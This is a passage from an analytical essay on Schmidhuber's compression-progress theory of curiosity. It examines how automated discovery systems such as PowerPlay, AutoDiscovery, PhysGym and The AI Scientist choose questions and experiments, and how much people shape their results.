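Mao and Zou's conclusion about the other relations is weaker, because the ratio depends on the precision of the recorded data. They assume a precision of one millionth of the data's standard deviation, which gives about 22 bits per reading. A relation with ordinary noise can't save most of those bits. For example, a relation with an R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance, so it saves ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.7 bits, per reading at any reasonable precision. The table shows how the ratio changes with precision, leaving out the bits for the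 formula.

| Recording precision, as a share of the standard deviation | Bits per reading without the relation | With the relation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.37 | 3.71 | 1.45 |
| One thousandth | 12.01 | 10.35 | 1.16 |
| One millionth | 21.98 | 20.32 | 1.08 |

Mao and Zou's own figure for an R² of 0.9 is 1.06, because they include the formula. That is still a saving of about 1.2 bits per reading, or 1,200 bits over 1,000 readings. Schmidhuber's reward depends on the number of bits saved, so this would be substantial progress by that measure.

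A relation with a ratio of 1 or below saves nothing on the existing data once the formula is included, but this may only be because there are too few readings. A relation with an R² of 0.5 saves half a bit per reading, so a 50-bit formula needs more than 100 readings before it gives a net saving. The 86 percent figure also owes much to a single template for damped oscillations, which accounts for 170 of the 252 entries. Only 36 entries have ratios above 1, so at least 134 of the 216 entries with ratios of 1 or below are copies of that template. The 28 relations with ratios between 1 and 1.5 do save bits.

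A high ratio shows that a relation is nearly exact at the chosen precision, but the relation may not be a law. For example, the volume of a crystal cell follows from its dimensions by geometry. The law relating a planet's speed to its distance has a ratio of 4.62 for Mercury but only 1.22 for Uranus, and three of the seven planets fall below 1.5. The planetary positions come from tables that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates from the laws of gravity and fits to observations, so they contain very little of the noise found in raw measurements. The law of free fall shortens the earlier record of a falling ball by a ratio of 2.9. This would drop to about 1.3 if the readings scattered by 10 mm instead of 2 mm and were recorded as finely as Mao and Zou assume.

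Mao and Zou accept that a law would rank low if its measurements were noisy. They have also published a prediction that no future relation from protein or chemical data will exceed 1.5 unless it is an identity or a conservation law, and a counterexample could prove their grading wrong.

### What people supply

People choose the language in which these programs write formulas, and that choice can determine the result. The Friedmann equation has nine nodes if the program has to write a cube as x × x × x, but seven if the number 3 is available as a symbol. Desmond gives another example from theories of inflation, a brief burst of expansion in the very early universe. Cosmologists have only three measured numbers to test these theories against. The shortest description used the formula exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) for the energy that drove the expansion, which is unlikely to follow from any sensible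 physics. Desmond and his colleagues then changed the code to favour combinations of symbols common in published theories of inflation. With one set of operations, the best formula became θ₀(θ₁ + log(φ)²), which looks more plausible because the score now includes physicists' earlier judgements.

People also supply the variables. Fang and colleagues told AI-Newton which objects were balls and which were springs, and gave it their positions and lengths, although they describe it as working without prior physical knowledge. They also supplied the derivative operation, and some of their experiments isolate a single effect. Chen and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, built 97 simulated physics problems to measure how much such help matters. A researcher can withhold the description of the apparatus, then the meanings of the variables, and finally their names. Even at the hardest level, the researcher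 gives the program a list of quantities it can set and tells it that an equation connects them to the result.

Finally, people choose data that contain a law. Mao and Zou (2026) report in *Pre-Registered Genesis Accounting for Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company's program combined "square" and "invert" to form 1/n², the pattern in hydrogen's energy levels. In their first test, they had calculated n from Rydberg's formula, which guaranteed the result. The program succeeded again when they took n from the labels that spectroscopists had assigned to each level, but Mao and Zou had still chosen a case whose answer they knew. They then used a mechanical procedure to select twelve data sets from various fields. The program found no formula that met its standard in any of the 34 pairs of variables extracted from them.

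## Machines that choose their own questions and experiments

The programs in the previous section tested only the first half of Schmidhuber's theory. The second half requires a machine to choose its own experiments based on how much compression progress it expects from them. Several systems now invent tasks or pick experiments, but the ones described here use simpler rewards than the full saving in bits.

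### PowerPlay

In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) describes a program that invents its own problems, and calls it a greedy but practical version of his theory. PowerPlay searches for a new task paired with a change to its problem solver. It accepts the first pair it finds where the old solver fails at the new task but the changed solver can do it and every earlier task. Making the solver simpler or faster also counts as a task. The search resembles Levin's, so it first tries tasks that are short to describe and quick to check.

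In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tried the idea on two small neural networks. One network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1, and each new task was to reverse the label of some point. The boundary between the labels was nearly straight at first and grew more curved as tasks accumulated. But the points had no correct labels, so the network was inventing tasks without discovering anything.

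The other network had 80 computing units and moved a small viewing window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Each task required it to reach a particular internal state and stop. The system completed 340 tasks in eight hours on an ordinary PC. Sixty-seven were new skills, with action sequences of up to 27 steps, and the other 273 simplified the network. On average, a new skill changed only 2.9 of the network's 1,120 connections, so the system was reusing most of what it had already learned.

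Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether its skills were useful for anything else. "Compression" in this system also meant smaller connection weights or less use of the connections, which is only loosely related to encoding a history of observations in fewer bits.

Schmidhuber lists several drawbacks of PowerPlay. It always takes the easiest acceptable task, so a long run of easy tasks may delay a hard and valuable one. Its basic version also uses a yes-or-no criterion, so a trivial new skill counts as much as a major one. A variant that adds up the time and space needed for all tasks partly corrects this.

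### Experiments written as small networks

Schmidhuber's 1990 controller sought situations in which its model would mispredict the next input, down to the last pixel. Scientists usually ask narrower questions, such as whether a ball will land to the left of a line. Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, designed a controller that asks questions of this kind:

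1. The controller writes the connection weights of a small network, which serves as the experiment.
2. The model reads those weights and predicts whether the answer will be yes or no.
3. The experiment runs, decides when to stop, and outputs its answer.
4. The model trains on the result, and the controller receives a reward for having surprised it.

In the first test, an agent moved through a two-dimensional field of forces that contained a hidden goal. The controller earned reward equal to the model's prediction error, which is safe here because the environment was deterministic, and lost a little reward for every time step. Over 30 runs, its experiments reached the goal more often per step than randomly written ones did, while a controller without the curiosity reward usually never reached it. Training gave the controller no information about the goal's location, so it found the goal only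 as a by-product of exploring. Its experiments also grew longer despite the penalty, probably because the model had learned to predict the short ones.

The second test used pure thought experiments, networks that calculated an answer without any contact with an environment. The reward, information gain, declined steadily after a short initial phase. Herrmann and colleagues point out that some decline is automatic, because each additional experiment changes an already trained model less. The calculations were also very short. A randomly generated network stopped after an average of 1.6 steps, and its answer contained no information about anything outside the network.

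They did not combine the two tests in one system, and they mention compression progress only as a possible alternative reward. They also doubt that a controller can write the weights of large networks directly. Language models avoid that difficulty because they can write experiments as ordinary code.

### AutoDiscovery

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, that starts with a data set and no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, and analyses the output. The system then measures how much the result changed the model's belief in the hypothesis.

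In the main experiments, the system queried GPT-4o 30 times on whether a hypothesis was true before showing it the result, and 30 times afterwards. It used Laplace's rule to compute the earlier belief from the first 30 answers and the later belief from all 60, and counted a surprise if the two fell on opposite sides of 0.5. Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true", which gives a belief of 0.78. If 3 of the next 30 are "true", the belief falls to 0.45, which is a surprise. If 9 are "true", the belief falls only to 0.55, which isn't a surprise, even though most of the later answers are "false".

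New hypotheses grow out of earlier ones like branches of a tree. To decide which branch to extend, the program gives each one a score:

score = share of surprises in the branch + C × √(2 ln N / n)

n is the number of tests in the branch, N is the number in the larger branch it belongs to, and C sets the strength of the bonus for trying something new. With C at 1, a branch with 4 surprises in 10 tests scores about 1.1, while a neighbouring branch with none in 2 tests scores about 1.6, so the program tries the less explored branch next.

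The reward is a coarse version of the information gain that Storck and colleagues used in 1995, because the search counts surprises but ignores their size. The search departs further from Schmidhuber's theory by not training the language model on its findings. The model is given earlier results from the same branch but is otherwise unchanged after 500 tests, so another branch can produce the same surprise again. The program removes duplicates at the end, whereas in Schmidhuber's design a result stops earning reward once the system has learned it.

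With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 data sets, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods using the same reward, and it did best on 17 of the sets. This shows only that it is good at surprising GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 1,620 hypotheses that the same search had found with four different rewards. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

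| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model says it is surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model says the hypothesis is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model says the hypothesis is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in the model's belief predicted human surprise far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But the choice of reward made almost no difference to how interesting or useful people found the hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues infer that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. A simpler explanation fits the figures equally well, which is that surprising people does little to interest them.

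The raters were also less expert than the paper's term "domain experts" suggests. They had a master's degree or doctorate in science, mathematics, computing or engineering, but not necessarily in the subject of the data. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

Searching for surprises also tends to select errors. If a program tests 500 false hypotheses on one data set, about 25 will pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, and those that contradict the model's expectations will count as discoveries. Description length offers some protection, because a result that barely passes the test saves less than 3 bits on the data, while specifying one hypothesis out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so the result would not shorten the description. AutoDiscovery's reward does not subtract the bits needed to specify the hypothesis. More of its surprises were relationships that the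 model expected but the data did not support, but a data set can fail to support a real relationship simply because it is too small.

Confirmation from new evidence therefore matters more than the ratings. Ai2 (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery found an unexpected signal in The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the most studied collections of cancer data, and that researchers at the health care organisation Providence then confirmed it. This case is promising, but users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May (Ai2, *Introducing AutoDiscovery*, 2026), and one success is little evidence of how many of the others would be confirmed.

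### Choosing measurements in PhysGym

AutoDiscovery can only reanalyse existing data. PhysGym, the set of 97 simulated physics problems from the previous section, tests whether a language model can decide what to measure. The model has to find the formula that connects several quantities to a result. It can run up to 100 experiments, setting the quantities and observing the result each time. Chen and colleagues tested three models from 2025. The table shows how many problems each model solved and, in parentheses, the average number of experiments in its successful attempts.

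| Information withheld | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 (10.6) | 61 (7.2) | 22 (7.5) |
| Description of the apparatus | 48 (12.9) | 40 (12.6) | 20 (12.6) |
| Also the meanings of the variables | 35 (15.5) | 31 (13.9) | 21 (12.0) |
| Also the names of the variables | 30 (20.6) | 27 (20.1) | 12 (10.9) |

A model with full information can often derive the formula from known physics and hardly needs to experiment. Without full information, the two stronger models ran two to three times as many experiments in their successful attempts but solved fewer than half as many problems. On problems with ten or more variables, they succeeded only when they had all the information. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models relied on prior knowledge because they could not design effective experiments.

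This is probably right, but the test doesn't distinguish poor experiments from poor use of the results. Giving the models measurements chosen by a good statistical method would separate the two problems. The models also used their knowledge unreliably, since they solved some problems with less information but failed the same ones with more.

These models are now old, so their scores are little evidence of what current ones can do. The more recent test by Huang and colleagues also let models request their own measurements, but in both tests people had already decided which relationship was worth finding.

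### Asking a language model what is interesting

Other systems choose questions using a language model's judgement. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to identify tasks that would be worthwhile for a learning agent. Agarwal and colleagues also list The AI Scientist among the systems that use a model's judgement in place of human interest, novelty or usefulness.

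The AI Scientist is a system that reads the literature on a topic, proposes research ideas, writes and runs the code for its experiments, and produces a finished paper (Vector Institute, *The AI Scientist*, 2026). *Nature* published the research on it in March 2026. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's threshold for acceptance, and they then withdrew it as planned.

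That result shows that the system can carry out a modest research project, but it is weaker evidence that it can choose one, because people selected the most promising work at each major stage of producing the submitted papers. The developers also built an automated reviewer that combines several language model judgements. It predicted real acceptance decisions with 69 percent balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Human reviewers in a comparable study agreed with one another 66 percent of the time. But the automated reviewer judges finished papers, so its accuracy doesn't show that the system can judge an idea before doing the work, as a scientist must.

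There is a good case for using a language model here, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may have absorbed distinctions that people make easily but can't define. It can rate a proposed experiment before anyone spends money on it, while compression progress can only be measured afterwards. Its training also lets it take importance into account, so it will rank a disease above the texture of a carpet, whereas the number of bits saved doesn't measure importance.

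Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that OMNI in effect chooses what a human would want to learn next. Humans and machines start with different knowledge and learn in different ways, so a subject that would teach a person a great deal may teach a machine little, and vice versa. A language model also has no special access to the limits of its own knowledge. Its ratings of a text reflect what people have said about similar texts, not how much the model would learn from it. AutoDiscovery's ratings offer some support for this, because GPT-4o's statements about its own surprise poorly predicted what surprised others.

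Human interest is also hard to copy. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) report that more than 100 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society helped rate research ideas written by AI. The project has collected over 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

How much the objection matters depends on who is supposed to learn. A machine choosing its own training material should be judged by its own progress, and human taste may mislead it. If it is writing papers for people, it should be judged by what they would learn, even if the machine already knew it all. Schmidhuber defines interestingness relative to an observer, so his theory covers both cases. AutoDiscovery's designers deliberately chose the language model as the observer, expecting the limits of its knowledge to approach those of human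 knowledge as models improve.

### Who posed the questions

The best-known discoveries by AI systems have mostly answered questions that people had already asked. Cao and Yang note that progress has been fastest in fields such as mathematics, programming and algorithm design, where a computer can check each answer quickly and with few resources. People give programs such as AlphaEvolve a problem and a fixed test for scoring solutions. The programs then propose solutions, score them and improve them in repeated rounds. They don't need curiosity to find a problem, and their success is strong evidence that machines can make discoveries without a reward for compression progress, at least when people supply the questions.

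Choosing questions seems harder for machines. Cao and Yang cite recent analyses which found that research ideas written by language models, unlike those of human researchers, cover a narrow range and mostly combine existing ideas. Language models also tend to favour their own output when they act as judges, which is a serious fault when they have to decide what is worth pursuing.

Krenn and Champion think that better engineering alone will not close this gap. They call on philosophers and scientists to define curiosity, surprise and interest in terms that a computer can calculate and that apply to both machines and people. As an example of how this might work, they cite Chef Watson, a 2013 IBM program that invented recipes. It measured novelty by how much a new dish would change the statistics of known recipes, estimated pleasantness from people's ratings of flavours, and looked for dishes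 that scored well on both. Professional chefs judged many of the results to be novel and pleasant.

Compression progress is already the kind of definition they want, since it is a number and applies to any observer with a working compressor. But Chef Watson needed a separate measure of pleasantness, because novelty alone would have led it to strange dishes nobody wanted to eat. A machine scientist rewarded only for surprise or saved bits would probably need a similar second measure.

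### New concepts and a fixed vocabulary

Cao and Yang argue that all these systems share a deeper limit, because they describe the world with concepts that people supplied. In their example, a model with no exposure to mathematics is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. In their view, no current system would invent the concept of number and reuse it later. They rank systems on four levels of autonomy and put The AI Scientist on the third, since it explores different research ideas but people still provide the field, the tools and the standard of success. They find no clear example of the top level, where a machine would invent both its concepts and its standards.

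A universal programming language can define any concept that a program can express, so the shortest description of some data may contain concepts that nobody has named. The claim that a fixed vocabulary limits compression is therefore wrong in its strongest form. Cao and Yang themselves mention DreamCoder, a program that solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into new functions, and uses these to solve later tasks. They reply that it works only in a narrow formal setting, with tasks and tests that people supply.

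The difficulty is finding a useful concept and keeping it long enough for its value to appear. Suppose a program contains a fragment of 40 bits. Defining it as a function takes 40 bits, and each use then takes 6. If the fragment occurs only once, the function makes the program 6 bits longer, so a compression-progress reward would be negative. If it occurs twice, the function reduces the total from 80 bits to 52, and if it occurs ten times, from 400 to 100. A learner that accepts only immediate savings would reject the function at its first use and might never benefit from later uses.

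Schmidhuber's controller is designed to maximize total future reward, so in principle it could accept a loss of 6 bits now for a gain of 300 later, but it would have to predict how often the concept will be useful, including in problems it has not yet met. Cao and Yang suggest that human science partly avoids the need for such predictions because many researchers follow their own curiosity, and some keep working on ideas that look useless to everyone else. They propose that machines might do the same, with a population of explorers retaining different unproven concepts.
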